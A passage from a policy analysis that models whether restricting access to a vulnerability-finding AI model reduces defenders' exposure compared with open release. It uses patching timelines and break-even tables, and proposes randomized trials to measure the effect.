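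Under restriction, only verified defenders get the model on day 0. Attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, and their attacks start on day 150. Verified defenders have patched by day 60 and have no exposure. The rest rely on slower fixes from vendors and patch by day 240, so they are exposed for 90 days. If u is the unverified share of defenders, the average exposure is:

u × (240 − 150) = 90u days

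This equals the 30 days under open release when u is one third. If more than a third of defenders are unverified, restriction is worse on average. If 20% are unverified, restriction is better on average, at 18 days, but the unverified defenders have three times the exposure they would have under open release.

The start date of day 150 fits a lag of about four months (120 days) plus the 30 days that attackers needed under open release. The table shows how the break-even share changes with the lag and the speed of vendors' fixes.

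| Lag of open-weight models | Attacks start | Unverified defenders patch | Their exposure | Restriction is worse if the unverified share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Day 90 | Day 240 | 150 days | 20% |
| 3 months | Day 120 | Day 240 | 120 days | 25% |
| 4 months | Day 150 | Day 240 | 90 days | 33% |
| 4 months, faster fixes | Day 150 | Day 210 | 60 days | 50% |
| 4 months, much faster fixes | Day 150 | Day 180 | 30 days | Never worse |
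| 6 months | Day 210 | Day 240 | 30 days | Never worse |
| 7 months | Day 240 | Day 240 | None | Never worse |

Whether restriction works better than open release can therefore depend on where the lag falls in AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. At four months, restriction does worse if it excludes more than a third of defenders, but at six or seven it can't do worse. Getting fixes to excluded defenders 60 days sooner would help as much as two more months of lag. Lohn recommends funding live patching, which repairs a system without restarting it, because organizations put off updates partly to avoid downtime. The NCSC goes further and advises patching within hours.

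Three of the example's assumptions are especially doubtful. The first is that attackers do nothing until day 150. If they instead use older models from day 30 to do a quarter as much damage per day, each of those days counts as a quarter of a day of exposure. Verified defenders then have 7.5 days of exposure and the others have 120, and the break-even share falls from 33% to 20%. The case for restriction therefore weakens as attackers' existing tools improve.

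The example also assumes that every excluded defender would have patched by day 60 if the model had been open. But a hospital with nobody to run the model might still have taken until day 240 to patch, in which case open release would have exposed it for 210 days. If a quarter of the unverified defenders are like this hospital, the break-even share doubles to two thirds. If at least a third are, restriction is never worse than open release.

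Finally, the excluded defenders could use the open-weight model when it arrives on day 120. If they then needed 60 days, they would patch by day 180, and restriction would never be worse than open release. A company that can't run an open-weight model, or doesn't trust one, could do the same with the hosted model if its developer lifted the restriction on day 120. In this example, restriction does harm when it continues after attackers get the open-weight model. Anthropic follows a similar principle for Fable 5, aiming to permit searches for flaws that other widely available models can already find.

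The share of defenders who are unverified depends on the kind of flaw. For a memory error in Firefox, the main defender is Mozilla, which has access, and its updates reach most users quickly. For a forgotten password on an internal server, every organization is its own defender, and nearly all of them are unverified. Attackers can also exploit a forgotten password with the models they already have. Restriction is therefore easier to justify for finding and exploiting zero-days in shared software than for the ordinary penetration testing that would uncover the password.

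### Measurements and missing comparisons

The lag is the only input in the example that comes close to being directly measured, and even that comes from comparing test scores rather than attacks. The patching dates are plausible but rough, and the average patching times from an American health official don't separate organizations with access to a restricted model from those without it. The 30 days before the first attack is a guess, and so is the assumption that a day of exposure harms every organization equally.

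The main analyses do not test the effect of restricting access, because none of them compares break-ins at real organizations with and without such restrictions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper is theoretical, Lohn weighs arguments, and AISI tests models.

Project Glasswing may allow a comparison, because its first 50 partners got Mythos Preview in April and most of the others got it in June. Researchers could check whether the early group had fewer serious flaws left by the time open-weight models matched Mythos Preview. But Anthropic chose the early partners for their importance, and companies such as Apple and Google would probably have patched faster even without early access.

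A developer with more qualified applicants than places could run a fairer test. It could admit some applicants at random and the rest three months later, and pay for an independent penetration test of both groups just before the second group joins. Counting the serious weaknesses that remain would be more informative than counting break-ins, which may be too rare among a few hundred organizations to reveal a difference.
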